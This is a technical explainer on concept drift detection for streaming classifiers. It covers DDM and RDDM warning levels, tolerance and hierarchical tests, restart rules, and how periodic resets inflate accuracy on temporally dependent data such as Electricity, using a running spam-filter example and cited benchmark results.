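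The main drawback is the extra computation, because ten filters need about ten times as much training as one. An operator who only wants to find the cause of an occasional alarm may prefer a frozen copy, which needs no training.

### Ignoring changes of normal size

Heinrichs takes a different approach and asks how large a change has to be before it justifies a response. With enough data, a test can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, but nobody would replace a model for that. Heinrichs therefore tests for *relevant deviations*, which are changes in a model's quality larger than a chosen tolerance Δ:

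|μ(t) − μ₀| > Δ.

Here μ(t) is the model's true quality at time t, such as its accuracy, and μ₀ is the baseline. The test estimates μ(t) by smoothing the measured results, and raises an alarm when the estimate differs from the baseline by more than the tolerance Δ plus a margin for noise. The margin accounts for repeated testing and for correlation between nearby results. It doesn't cover training variance that makes the learner slowly get better and worse, because that changes μ(t) itself, so the tolerance has to cover it.

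To choose the tolerance, an operator could run the learner on data believed to be stationary, save copies at intervals, and score them all on the same large test set. Suppose this shows that the spam filter's true error rate normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. A tolerance of 0.03 would cover three standard deviations. Adding three standard deviations of sampling noise, for windows of 10,000 messages, would put the alarm limit at an error rate of 0.140. About one window in 16,000 would then raise a false alarm, compared with one in five when the limit allows only for sampling noise.

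The new limit makes the method less sensitive to drift. If a drift raised the filter's long-run error rate from 0.10 to 0.13, only about one window in six would cross the limit. The method also depends on finding a suitable calibration period. The tolerance will be too large if the data drifted during that period, and too small if the learner later becomes less stable, for instance after a restart.

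In Heinrichs's experiments, even a small tolerance greatly reduced false alarms. With no tolerance, two versions of the test raised false alarms on the accuracy of the continuously trained network in 16% and 31% of runs, although the target was 5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, neither raised any. On the network's confidence, a tolerance cut one version's false alarms from 96% of runs to 3%.

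The test still detected changes reliably when they were clearly larger than the tolerance. When the best possible accuracy fell by five points, the version with 16% false alarms detected the change in 99% of runs at a tolerance of four points. Detection was much less reliable when the tolerance was close to the size of the change. The shift in class balance raised the best possible accuracy by about 2.4 points, and the test detected this in every run at a tolerance of one point but in only 15% of runs at two points.

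The test's false-alarm guarantee is only approximate for limited data, and the operator must fix the length of the monitoring period in advance. In simulations with a constant true accuracy, independent noise, a baseline of 40 measurements and no tolerance, the same version raised false alarms in 4.9% of runs. With correlated noise, the rate was about 20%. A baseline of 200 measurements and a tolerance of two points lowered it to 0.1% or less.

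A tolerance removes alarms caused by small training fluctuations but doesn't identify the cause of a large change in the error rate. The newsletter that raises the filter's error rate by eight points would still trigger an alarm. Heinrichs would count that alarm as correct, because the test is meant to detect any relevant change in quality, but someone who wants to know whether the data changed would count it as false.

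### Confirming an alarm with a second test

Hierarchical detectors continuously run a test that takes little compute, and run a more thorough one only when the first raises an alarm. Lu and colleagues call these the detection layer and the validation layer. The detector reports a drift only if both tests detect it.

Yu, Abraham and colleagues (2017), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing*, give formulas for the effect on errors. If the tests have false-alarm probabilities α₁ and α₂ and miss drifts with probabilities β₁ and β₂, and if they err independently, the combination has

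false-alarm probability α₁α₂ and missed-drift probability β₁ + (1 − β₁)β₂.

For example, if α₁ = 0.10 and α₂ = 0.05, only 0.5% of stationary streams produce a confirmed alarm. If β₁ = 0.05 and β₂ = 0.10, the share of drifts missed rises from 5% to 14.5%.

Independence is a poor assumption if both tests use the live learner's errors. After the newsletter, the filter's error rate really is 18%, so a more careful test of the same errors would confirm the rise. A second test of this kind can remove alarms caused by chance but not those caused by training.

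Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri (2016), in *Hierarchical Change-Detection Tests*, measured how much a second test can reduce chance alarms. After each alarm, their method tests whether the most recent data come from a different distribution than the data used to set up the detector. If it finds no difference, the detector restarts with its old settings. They tried this on 1,000 sequences of sensor readings from an industrial X-ray machine, each with six abrupt changes. The second test reduced the false-positive rate from between 11% and 13% to between 2% and 3%. The average delay in detecting a change was between 227 and 247 readings, and the second test added at most about two.

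Because confirmation reduces false alarms, the first test can also be more sensitive. However, confirmation brought no benefit in a simulation where the first test was given the distributions before and after the change. Alippi and colleagues warn that a second test with a nominal error rate of 5% will confirm more than 5% of false alarms, because the first test has already selected data that look unusual. Since they monitored sensor readings rather than a classifier's errors, their results do not show whether confirmation helps with training variance.

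Yu and colleagues designed a second test that does not use the live learner:

1. Take the W examples before the alarm and the W examples after it.
2. Train a new classifier on the earlier examples and measure its error rate on the later ones.
3. Mix all the examples, split them randomly into two equal sets, train another classifier on one set and test it on the other. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Confirm the drift if the error rate from step 2 is among the highest 5%.

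A bad update to the spam filter cannot affect the result, because the test does not use the filter. The new classifiers have training variance too, but it affects the random splits as much as the original split. The test is therefore a promising way to separate training variance from drift. However, in Yu and colleagues' procedure, the live classifier changes only after a confirmed drift, so its errors contain no training variance between drifts, and their experiments do not test this advantage.

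In the experiments, the second test removed false alarms raised by a sensitive first test, which tracked four measures of the classifier's accuracy. The average delay rose from 458 to 482 examples on SEA and changed by at most seven on three other streams. These figures leave out the time needed for confirmation, because the algorithm dates a confirmed drift to the original alarm. The second test needs W labelled examples after that alarm, so an operator who wants confirmation must wait for at least W more examples.

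A slow first test also makes confirmation harder. If an alarm comes 458 examples after a drift and W is 500, more than 90% of the "earlier" examples already follow the new concept, so the second test has little difference to detect. Yu and colleagues found that confirmation made the detector miss some extra drifts, mainly on a stream with gradual changes. On a collection of 9,324 emails, their two-layer detector missed a probable drift near message 1,800 that the detectors without a second test found. Training 1,000 classifiers after every alarm also takes a lot of computation, although the training can run in parallel.

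Labels can also be expensive. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) reduces the number needed by running a first test without labels and requesting them for a second test only when the first detects a possible drift. In one version, the first test looks for changes in each input feature separately, so training variance in the live learner cannot trigger it. But this test also misses real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and the second test then never runs.

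## The warning state

A warning state lets a system start collecting labelled examples before an alarm, whereas a second test makes the operator wait for them afterwards. Many detectors have a warning threshold below the alarm threshold. While the error rate is between the two thresholds, the system prepares a replacement for the learner but does not use it yet.

### Between the two thresholds

According to Lu and colleagues, DDM was the first detector to define both a warning level and a drift level. In the original design by Gama and colleagues, the system starts storing examples when the error rate reaches the warning level. If the error rate then falls back, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the current learner. If the error rate reaches the drift level, the system trains a new learner on only the stored examples, so that the training set contains as much of the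 new concept and as little of the old one as possible.

A learner that updates after every example can train during the warning, so the system doesn't have to store anything. Victor (2022), in *NotWarning e DynamicWarning*, a doctoral thesis from the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, describes the usual routine:

1. The live learner makes a prediction, and the detector reports one of three states: stable, warning or drift.
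2. In the warning state, the system trains an auxiliary learner on the example, after creating one if the warning has just begun.
3. If the state returns to stable, the system discards the auxiliary learner.
4. If the state changes to drift, the auxiliary learner replaces the live one and the detector starts again.
5. In every state, the live learner also trains on the example.

A cancelled warning doesn't harm the live learner, which keeps learning throughout. But if an alarm comes straight from the stable state, the system has no trained replacement and must install an untrained learner. Unlike the text, Victor's pseudocode resets the auxiliary learner only when the next warning begins, so an alarm without a new warning would install the learner left over from the last cancelled warning.

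DDM rarely skips the warning, because its running error rate moves slowly. After 1,000 messages at an error rate of 0.10, the warning and alarm levels are 0.0095 apart and each error raises the running rate by about 0.0009, so at least ten errors separate a warning from an alarm. However, if the stored minimum is zero, the next error causes an alarm without a warning. ADWIN, CUSUM and FHDDM don't use a warning level, as Victor notes, so in this routine their alarms always install an untrained learner.

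### Warnings that come too early or too late

In the earlier example, the spam filter's error rate jumped from 0.10 to 0.30 after 1,000 messages. DDM gave a warning about 49 messages later and an alarm after about 103, so the new filter would start with about 54 examples. Changing the multiplier for the warning level changes this number:

| Warning multiplier | Messages from drift to warning | Examples collected by the alarm | Chance of a warning in a single check without drift |
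|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 | 79 | 31% |
| 2 (DDM's default) | 49 | 54 | 16% |
| 2.5 | 75 | 28 | 7% |

The last column assumes that the stored minimum equals the true error rate. The chances of a warning are high because the running error rate has to rise by only about one standard deviation to cause one at the default multiplier.

With a low warning level, the detector therefore collects more examples, but a warning is also more likely to be active already when the drift begins. If a chance warning started 200 messages before the drift in this example and lasted until the alarm, the new filter would train on about 200 old messages and 103 new ones. On a stream like SINE, where the labels reverse, about two thirds of the training examples would then have the wrong labels. A learner that weights all the examples equally would start by predicting the old concept.

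ECDD has the opposite problem. Lu and colleagues give its warning level as half the control limit, p̂ + 0.5·L·σ. With the settings used earlier, the spam filter's warning level is 0.268 and its alarm level is 0.436. One error raises the recent average from 0.10 to 0.28, which triggers a warning, and one correct prediction then lowers it to 0.224, which cancels the warning. A third error in a row sets off the alarm, and the new filter starts with three examples.

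No fixed warning level can avoid both problems, because the training set should ideally begin where the drift begins, and the detector does not know where that is. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues more broadly that any choice of which examples to train on when a stream changes involves a dilemma.

### Warnings caused by training variance

A burst of errors from training can cause a warning that lasts much longer than the burst. Suppose the spam filter has run for 10,000 messages at an error rate of 0.10 when the unusual newsletter from the previous section arrives. A bad update from training on it raises the error rate to 0.18 for 500 messages, and then the filter recovers. If errors arrive at their expected rate, DDM gives a warning about 390 messages after the newsletter, and the burst ends before the running error rate reaches the drift level.

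But the 40 extra errors stay in DDM's running average, which falls only as more messages dilute them. The warning continues for about 1,800 messages after the filter has recovered. When the warning ends, the system discards the auxiliary filter, which has trained on about 1,900 messages, all from the unchanged distribution.

A real drift during this period would cause more trouble. Suppose the spammers change their methods 1,000 messages into the warning and the error rate jumps to 0.30. DDM raises its alarm after about 154 messages, roughly half the usual delay, because the running error rate was already high. However, 87% of the new filter's training examples are from before the drift, so the filter is worse than it would have been without the false warning.

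If the error rate fluctuates around the warning level, the warning can switch on and off repeatedly. Each time it switches off, the system discards the auxiliary learner, and the next one starts untrained. During a gradual drift, this can throw away examples of the new concept shortly before the alarm. The size of the final training set then depends mostly on when the warning last switched on. Raising the warning level would prevent some of these interruptions but leave fewer examples when a real drift occurs.

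Some detectors use warnings to prevent false alarms as well as to collect examples. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes a window-based detector that cannot report a drift until two warning conditions hold. A looser version of ADWIN's test must detect a change, and the average error rate must change between sliding windows. This can prevent some alarms caused by chance, but it helps less against training variance, because both conditions depend on the live learner's errors and a bad update can satisfy both.

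### How DDM loses sensitivity

The longer a stable period lasts, the more slowly DDM reacts to the same drift. When the error rate jumps from 0.10 to 0.30, DDM raises an alarm after about 103 messages if the stable period lasted 1,000 messages, and after about 607 if it lasted 40,000. The old filter makes about 21 extra errors during the shorter delay and about 121 during the longer one.

A simple approximation explains the growth. To cause an alarm, the running rate has to rise by about two standard deviations, or 2√(p(1 − p)/n) after n stable examples. If the true error rate has risen by Δ, each new example lifts the average by about Δ/n. The number of examples needed is therefore about

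k ≈ 2√(p(1 − p)·n)/Δ,

as long as k is small compared with n. For the spam filter this is 3√n, which gives 600 messages after 40,000 stable ones and 3,000 after a million.

The approximation is inaccurate for small drifts after a short history. If the error rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.13, DDM needs about 3,750 messages to reach the drift level after 1,000 stable ones, and about 4,540 after 40,000. With the short history, the drift level is so far above 0.10 that the average reaches it only once most of the messages in it are new. A long history is therefore mainly a problem for large drifts, which a detector should find quickly.

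The warning also comes later. After 40,000 stable messages, it comes about 301 messages after the drift, and the system then collects about 306 examples before the alarm. The new filter starts out much better with these than it would with 54, but the system runs a bad filter for a long time first.

### The Reactive Drift Detection Method

Barros, Cabral and colleagues introduced the Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) in 2017 to correct this loss of sensitivity. It keeps DDM's running error rate, standard deviation and stored minimum, but limits how long a stable period or a warning can last:

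1. After each prediction, RDDM updates its statistics and stores the result as a 0 or 1.
2. Once it has seen a minimum number of examples, it compares the error rate with a warning level and a drift level, as DDM does.
3. If a concept grows too long without an alarm, it drops the oldest results and recalculates its statistics from the recent ones. The learner itself does not change.
4. If a warning lasts too long, it raises an alarm even though the error rate has not reached the drift level.

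In the Python library CapyMOA, the documentation page *RDDM* lists default multipliers of 1.773 for a warning and 2.258 for a drift, compared with 2 and 3 for the library's version of DDM. By default, RDDM recalculates after 40,000 examples, keeps the latest 7,000, and allows a warning to last 1,400 examples. A second library uses the same values, but its documentation (Haug, 2022, *module change_detection.tornado.rddm*) has only "Todo" in place of an explanation of each setting.

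Some surveys give different levels. Khan and Sadaoui print 2 and 3 for RDDM, which are DDM's values. The difference matters, because the lower levels account for much of RDDM's extra speed. The table shows how many messages the spam filter's jump from 0.10 to 0.30 would take to cause an alarm:

| Multipliers | After 40,000 stable messages | After 7,000 stable messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 607 | 259 |
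| 1.773 and 2.258 | 380 | 160 |

On a long stable stream, RDDM's delay would therefore vary between about 160 messages just after a recalculation and 380 just before the next one.

The lower drift level also makes chance alarms more likely, because the running error rate has to rise by only about 1.26 standard deviations instead of 2. In a single comparison with a known error rate, the probability of such a rise is about 10%, compared with 2.3% for DDM. RDDM's levels are closer together, which leaves less time to collect examples. After 7,000 stable messages, the new filter would start with about 63 examples, whereas DDM's levels would give it about 132.

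However, RDDM by default waits for 129 examples before it tests for drift, compared with 30 for DDM. At an error rate of 0.10, this reduces the chance of a stored minimum of zero from about 4% to roughly one in a million.

The limit on warnings can help detect a small drift, but it can also cause false alarms from training variance. Suppose the spam filter's error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.11 after 7,000 messages and stays there. If errors arrive at the expected rate, DDM gives a warning about 5,600 messages after the rise but never raises an alarm. RDDM gives a warning about 3,600 messages after the rise and raises an alarm 1,400 messages later. If the spammers caused the rise, RDDM has found a drift that DDM would miss. If the filter's own updates caused it, the alarm is false, and the system replaces a filter trained on 12,000 messages with one trained on 1,400.

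### Evidence on RDDM

Two of RDDM's designers, Barros and Santos, published a broad comparison of drift detectors in 2018. According to *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, they found RDDM and HDDM_A the best at improving classification accuracy.

Independent results are less favourable. In their 2026 benchmark, which used default settings, Iovine and colleagues found RDDM among the detectors more prone to false alarms, as its lower drift level would suggest. DDM limited false alarms effectively but responded more slowly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) tested four kinds of gradual drift. RDDM detected at least 99% of the drifts of each kind, but only 7% to 8% of its alarms were correct. A detector that raises so many false alarms will detect most drifts partly by chance.

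Khan and Sadaoui write that RDDM is more accurate than DDM in most scenarios, but in their experiments it had the lowest score of five detectors on abrupt drifts with a Hoeffding tree. RDDM's main improvement is that it shortens its history, but each synthetic stream had only 40,000 examples, too few to trigger this. The result therefore reflects RDDM's other changes, such as its lower levels, if the software used RDDM's defaults.

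These findings are compatible with RDDM's good accuracy in the 2018 comparison. If a learner recovers quickly, a false alarm may reduce its accuracy only a little, and responding earlier to a real drift may improve it more. An operator who investigates every alarm, or whose learner is slow to train, has more reason to prefer DDM's slower response.

### Background trees in an adaptive random forest

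An adaptive random forest applies the same idea to each tree separately, training a replacement in the background while the old tree continues to vote. The forest can therefore replace one tree without discarding what the others have learned.

The quality of the new tree still depends on the time between the warning and the alarm. Suppose a tree's error rate is 0.10 over 1,000 messages and then jumps to 0.30. Its detector uses the basic version of ADWIN, with δ = 0.01 for a warning and δ = 0.001 for a drift. The warning comes after about 196 messages and the alarm after about 239, so the background tree has trained on only about 43 messages when it starts to vote. The forest gives each example a random weight that averages six, as Khan and Sadaoui describe, so the tree trains on these 43 messages as if there were about 258. The repetition helps its leaves split sooner but adds no new information.

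A false warning that never leads to an alarm doesn't affect the forest's votes, but it takes computing time. If all ten trees were in the warning state at once, the forest would have to train 20 trees. A false warning followed by a false alarm is worse, because the forest then replaces a tree needlessly, which can cause a burst of errors.

### Experiments with and without warnings

Victor tested whether training a new learner on the examples from a warning improves accuracy. The test used an artificial detector that was given the location of each drift. With a real detector, the effect would have been hard to measure, because changing the warning level also changes when warnings start and how often they are false. Each warning began immediately after the drift and lasted for 8, 21 or 55 examples, and the alarm came on the next example. In one version the new learner trained on the warning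 examples, and in the other it started untrained. Both versions raised the alarm at the same time, so any difference in accuracy came from the training examples.

The streams came from five generators, and each had four drifts and 20,000, 80,000 or 130,000 examples. Victor tested abrupt drifts and gradual ones with transitions of 500 examples, used naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree as classifiers, and repeated each experiment 30 times. In most situations tested, leaving out the warning examples reduced test-then-train accuracy, and the differences were statistically significant.

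This is good evidence that a new learner benefits from even a small number of recent examples. But the artificial warnings never began before a drift and were never false, so on abrupt drifts the training set contained only the new concept. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of a warning but not the harm from an early one. Its main comparisons also counted how often one version was significantly better, which gives a small but consistent gain the same weight as a large one.

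Victor then proposed two ways to depend less on the detector's warnings. NotWarning ignores them and trains each new learner on a set number of examples before it makes predictions. It also avoids training auxiliary learners that the system later discards. DynamicWarning still uses warnings, but can fall back on NotWarning's method depending on how many examples the system has stored. The thesis tested both with DDM, FHDDM, RDDM and a fourth detector, using training sets of 8, 21 and 55 examples. Victor calls their performance competitive with the usual routine and reports promising results on synthetic streams. A guaranteed minimum prevents an untrained replacement, but even 55 examples may be far too few for a learner that needs hundreds.

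In the thesis, Victor also objects to how researchers compare detectors. Many studies rank them by the accuracy of the learner after restarts, which favors a detector that collects a better training set, even if its alarms are no better. For instance, DDM's new learner starts with the warning examples, while FHDDM's starts with none. Victor therefore recommends giving every new learner the same number of training examples when comparing detectors. By this standard, the high accuracy reported for RDDM is weak evidence about the quality of its alarms.

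## Restarting the model after an alarm

A drift alarm affects the learner only through a restart rule, and restart rules differ mainly in how much of the old training they discard. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl) explains this in terms of the period that a model's training data covers. Moving the end of the period forward adds new examples, and a learner that keeps updating does this without any alarm. Moving the start forward removes old examples, which helps if they are misleading but does harm if they are still valid.

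### What each rule keeps

Suppose the spam filter's error rate after training on n messages from an unchanged distribution is

0.10 + 20/(n + 100).

It starts at 0.30, falls to 0.12 after 900 messages and slowly approaches 0.10. A false alarm occurs after 10,000 messages, when the error rate is 0.102. The last column of the table counts all the later errors beyond those the old filter would have made if it had kept training:

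| Rule | What remains after the alarm | Error rate just after the false alarm | Extra errors in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Nothing | 0.300 | 92 |
| Swap in a background model | A model trained since the warning, here on 54 messages | 0.230 | 84 |
| Retrain on a recent window | A model trained on the latest 500 messages | 0.133 | 56 |
| Keep the old model in an ensemble | The old model and a new one | Close to 0.102 if the old model outvotes the new one | Few |
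| No restart, constant updating | Everything | 0.102 | 0 |

Ross and colleagues assume a full reset in their experiments with ECDD, in which the system discards all previous data and starts learning from the next example. This makes sense if the labels have reversed, as on SINE, because nearly everything the old model learned is then wrong. After a false alarm, a full reset does more harm than any other restart rule.

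Retraining on a recent window gives the new model a better start, but the system has to store the examples, and the window may include some from before the drift. If an alarm comes 100 messages after an abrupt drift and the window holds 500, 80% of the training examples follow the old concept. How well a background model avoids training on old examples depends on when the warning began.

An ensemble can keep the old model and weight each member's vote by its recent accuracy. The old model then keeps its influence after a false alarm but loses it after a real drift. Storing and running old models takes memory and computing time, and some may never be useful again. They are most useful when concepts return. In Oda's analysis of the abrupt INSECTS stream, the first, third and sixth of the six segments had almost the same relationship between inputs and labels, so a model saved from the first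 could have been reused in the other two.

A system can also do without restarts. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (Read, 2018) argues for adapting the model continuously instead of monitoring its errors and resetting it. False alarms cannot harm such a learner, because alarms don't affect it. But it may adapt slowly, especially if it weights all examples equally, as naive Bayes does.

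### The value of the model that a reset discards

After a needless reset, the new model has to repeat training that the old one had already done. With the error curve above, a full reset causes about 14 extra errors if the filter had trained on 100 messages, 48 if it had trained on 1,000, and 92 if it had trained on 10,000. About half of those 92 errors come in the first 1,000 messages after the reset.

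After a real drift, the old model is worth less, so there is less to lose. Suppose a drift raises the old filter's error rate to a new level, where it stays, while a new filter could follow the same error curve as before. The new filter makes more errors at first and then catches up:

| Old filter's error rate after the drift | Messages until a full reset has paid for itself |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (no drift) | Never |
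| 0.13 | About 2,040 |
| 0.15 | About 930 |
| 0.20 | About 250 |
| 0.30 | None |

Resetting after a mild drift can be a mistake if the next drift comes before the new filter has caught up with the old one, even if the alarm was correct. If the old filter also keeps learning, its error rate falls too, and the reset takes longer to become worthwhile or never does.

Aguiar and Cano, in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, compared replacing the whole model with replacing part of it. They ran three versions of a Hoeffding tree on synthetic streams with one drift each. The first, a plain tree, only kept learning. The second used ADWIN, started training a new tree at the warning and switched to it at the alarm. The third, a Hoeffding adaptive tree, monitored each branch and replaced only those where it detected a drift.

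| What the drift changed | Plain tree | Whole tree replaced | Branches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one class | 66.9% | 50.1% | 70.7% |
| All of one class | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.6% |
| Parts of several classes | 60.8% | 44.9% | 65.2% |
| All of several classes | 58.8% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Replacing the whole tree lowered accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points, while replacing branches raised it by about 4. The drop was smallest when the drift changed several classes entirely, which fits the idea that a reset does less harm when less of the old model is still valid. Those were also the only drifts where the new tree was temporarily more accurate than the plain tree, but the plain tree was more accurate again by the end of the stream.

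The losses are surprisingly large. ADWIN averaged only about four false alarms on the stationary streams in the same benchmark, and a few restarts would not normally cause a 15-point loss. The restarts may have caused further alarms, since a false alarm leads to an undertrained model, which can trigger another alarm. Aguiar and Cano point out that some detectors raise an alarm when a tree improves, and a new tree improves constantly.

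### False alarms and error in 36 configurations

In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder tested directly whether better detection leads to a better learner. They used 500 synthetic streams of each of four types: SEA, Sine, Agrawal (simulated loan decisions) and RandomRBF (clusters of points that belong to different classes). Each stream had 1,000 examples and one abrupt drift near the middle.

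The three learners were logistic regression, a Hoeffding tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier with a memory of 200 examples, and all kept updating between restarts. Three detectors, ADWIN, FHDDM and KSWIN, were each run at six sensitivity settings. KSWIN compares the distribution of recent values with that of earlier ones. For comparison, an "oracle" reset the learner exactly at the drift, and a passive baseline never reset it.

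An alarm counted as correct if it came within 100 examples before or after the drift. Counting early alarms is unusual, but resetting the model shortly before a drift has much the same effect as resetting it shortly after. The researchers repeated the analysis counting only alarms after the drift as correct, and their conclusions did not change.

Four stream types, three learners and three detectors give 36 configurations. In 26 of them, runs with more false alarms had a significantly higher test-then-train error. In two they had a lower error, and the other eight showed no significant relationship. The two configurations with lower error both used ADWIN, possibly because this scheme counts an alarm 150 examples after the drift as false, although resetting the model then may still help.

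The benefit of detection depended on the severity of the drift. Detection clearly reduced the error on Sine, where the labels flip, and it also helped on Agrawal. On RandomRBF, the Hoeffding tree and logistic regression improved slightly, but the nearest-neighbour classifier did less well. On SEA, where the drift is mild, even the oracle did about as well as the passive baseline, and runs in which a detector found the drift had a higher error than either.

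Late detection was usually harmful. The error rose with the delay between the drift and the first alarm in 23 configurations. It fell in three, all of which combined the nearest-neighbour classifier with FHDDM. Repeated correct alarms were often harmful too. Among the 29 configurations with enough data, more correct alarms went with a higher error in 12 and a lower error in two. This makes sense because a second reset after the same drift discards examples of the new concept.

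These correlations do not prove that the resets caused the extra errors. A run with an unlucky burst of errors has a higher error rate and is also more likely to set off a false alarm. Similarly, a detector is more likely to find a drift that raises the error rate a lot, which may explain part of the high error in the SEA runs with a detection. The comparison between the oracle and the passive baseline avoids both problems, because neither uses the errors to decide whether to reset. It suggests that a perfectly timed reset helps on Sine but gains little on SEA.

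The short streams also make resets look worse, because a new learner had only about 500 examples in which to catch up. On the spam filter's error curve, a reset prevents more errors than it causes within 500 messages only if the drift raises the old filter's error rate by more than seven percentage points. Vaquet and Hinder's finding that passive updating is good enough for mild drift may therefore not hold for streams with long periods between drifts, especially if the learner is slow to forget old data.

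### A rule that detects nothing

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (Bifet, 2017) showed that a "detector" that detects nothing can improve a classifier's accuracy. This detector signals a change every 60 examples, according to *Burst detection-based selective classifier resetting* (Wares, Isaacs and Elyan, 2021). With naive Bayes on the Electricity dataset, it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for EDDM, 81.2% for DDM and 79.2% for CUSUM.

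Bifet attributes the gain to temporal dependence, which means that nearby examples in the stream resemble each other. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, measured this dependence on Electricity. The price goes down in 58% of the records and up in 42%. But after a fall, the next record is also a fall 87% of the time, and after a rise, the next is also a rise 83% of the time. These figures account for the 85% accuracy of a predictor that always repeats the last label:

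0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 0.85.

A reset makes a classifier behave more like this predictor. A new model has seen only recent examples, which often have the same label, so it tends to predict that label again. In Žliobaitė's test of random alarms, one predictor always chose the most common label since the last alarm. It was right 58% of the time with no alarms and 85% of the time with an alarm after every example.

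Runs of equal labels may be only part of the explanation. On Electricity they last six to eight records on average, or three to four hours. A classifier reset every 60 records has trained on about 30 records on average, or 15 hours of data. It may also benefit from fitting that day's price patterns, which a model trained on two years of data would average out.

Pesaranghader and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested MDDM, their detector with a weighted window, against other detectors and a rule that resets every 100 examples. These are their results for naive Bayes on Electricity:

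| Rule | Resets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | 0 | 73.4% |
| Page-Hinkley | 10 | 78.0% |
| CUSUM | 28 | 79.2% |
| MDDM, δ = 0.000001 | 126 | 83.5% |
| DDM | 143 | 81.2% |
| MDDM, δ = 0.001 | 209 | 85.0% |
| MDDM, δ = 0.01 | 265 | 85.8% |
| Reset every 100 examples | 453 | 84.8% |

The MDDM rows are for the version with geometric weights. Accuracy mostly rises with the number of resets, and making MDDM more sensitive raised accuracy at each step. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. On Forest Covertype, a stream of tree-cover records, resetting naive Bayes every 100 examples raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 87.7%. That is still below the 91.4% that Gower-Winter and colleagues found for simply repeating the last label.

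Data preparation can even introduce the correlation. Souza and colleagues report that repeating the last label is right 43% of the time on the original Poker-hand dataset, as it would be if the labels were independent, but 75% of the time on the widely used version distributed with MOA.

To correct for this, Bifet and colleagues proposed a score that compares a classifier's accuracy p₀ with the accuracy p′ of repeating the last label:

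κ⁺ = (p₀ − p′)/(1 − p′).

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does no better than repeating the last label scores 0. On Electricity, naive Bayes scores about 0.06 with a reset every 60 examples and −0.28 with DDM. The periodic resets still do better than DDM, but they barely improve on repeating the last label, which doesn't use the inputs. In a survey of 16 published results on Electricity, only six were better than repeating the last label.

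### Periodic resets and batch forests

Gower-Winter and colleagues extended the comparison to 11 real or partly real streams. They paired naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree with several detectors, and also reset each of them at fixed intervals, usually every 60 examples. The table gives the accuracy of naive Bayes on five of the streams:

| Stream | Repeat the last label | Never reset | DDM | ADWIN | Periodic reset |
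|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8% | 76.3% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| Forest Covertype | 91.4% | 56.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Rialto | 0.0% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 30.3% | 34.9% |
| INSECTS, abrupt | 25.0% | 53.6% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 54.2% |
| INSECTS, incremental | 15.9% | 46.5% | 52.5% | 52.6% | 39.2% |

Periodic resets beat both detectors on Electricity and Covertype, where labels come in long runs. The detectors were clearly better on the INSECTS streams, which lack such runs. Periodic resets hurt the Hoeffding tree even more, reducing its accuracy on the abrupt INSECTS stream from 54.9% to 40.0%. Resets also helped on Rialto, a ten-class stream in which the label changes after every example. Recent examples must have been more useful there for a reason other than runs of equal labels, such as frequent drift.

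The researchers also tested random forests that train in batches, with no drift detector. One version trained only on the latest block of data, which held 50 to 5,000 examples depending on the stream. Another retrained from scratch on all the data so far whenever a new block arrived. The version that kept all the data was more accurate on eight of the 11 streams. The largest difference was on Yoga, where it reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for the version that used only the latest block. The exceptions were Electricity and the two INSECTS streams. The designers of INSECTS deliberately introduced drift, so it makes sense that discarding old data helped there.

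An adaptive random forest that updated after every example had the best median rank of all the methods. When the researchers made it learn in blocks like the batch forests, at least one of the two retrained batch forests beat it on every stream. They ask what purpose a drift detector serves if storing data and retraining works so well. But a batch forest can also use each stored example many times, so the comparison does not isolate the detector's effect. Storing everything may also be impossible on a fast stream, and retraining becomes slower as the data accumulate.

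Researchers often argue that a detector must have found real drifts because the classifier became more accurate with it. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if finding drift always improved accuracy, an improvement could have other causes, such as periodic resets. A detector can also find a real drift without improving accuracy, as the oracle did on SEA.

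They also call drift detection itself "ill-posed", because on most real streams nobody can verify when the data changed. This argument is less convincing for streams with known change points.

### When old examples are worth keeping

The two sets of results are compatible because a needless reset affects the learner differently in each. On Vaquet and Hinder's streams, the examples before a drift were independent draws from one distribution, so old examples were as useful as new ones, and a false alarm only deprived the learner of training data. On Electricity, recent examples are much more informative than old ones, but naive Bayes weights them all equally unless something makes it discard old ones. Even a reset at a random moment can therefore improve its predictions.

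Without this advantage, the same rule would raise the error rate, as the spam filter's error curve shows. If the messages were independent and their distribution never changed, a filter reset every 60 messages would average an error rate of about 26%, compared with little more than 10% for a filter that had trained for a long time.

Read points out that drift itself creates temporal dependence. If a stream switches between concepts at unknown times, recent examples carry information about which concept is active, and therefore about the next label. When frequent resets give high accuracy, accuracy alone doesn't show whether it comes from runs of the same label, from tracking real changes, or from both.

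The effect of a restart also depends on whether the learner has another way to adapt. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) tested alarms generated at random, independently of the classifier's errors. Each of 500 synthetic streams contained 500 batches of 200 examples and between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts. The classifier was trained on the first batch and then stayed frozen until an alarm, when the system rebuilt it. Higher accuracy was associated mainly with fewer missed drifts, but also with a somewhat higher rate of false alarms. This held for five types of classifier.

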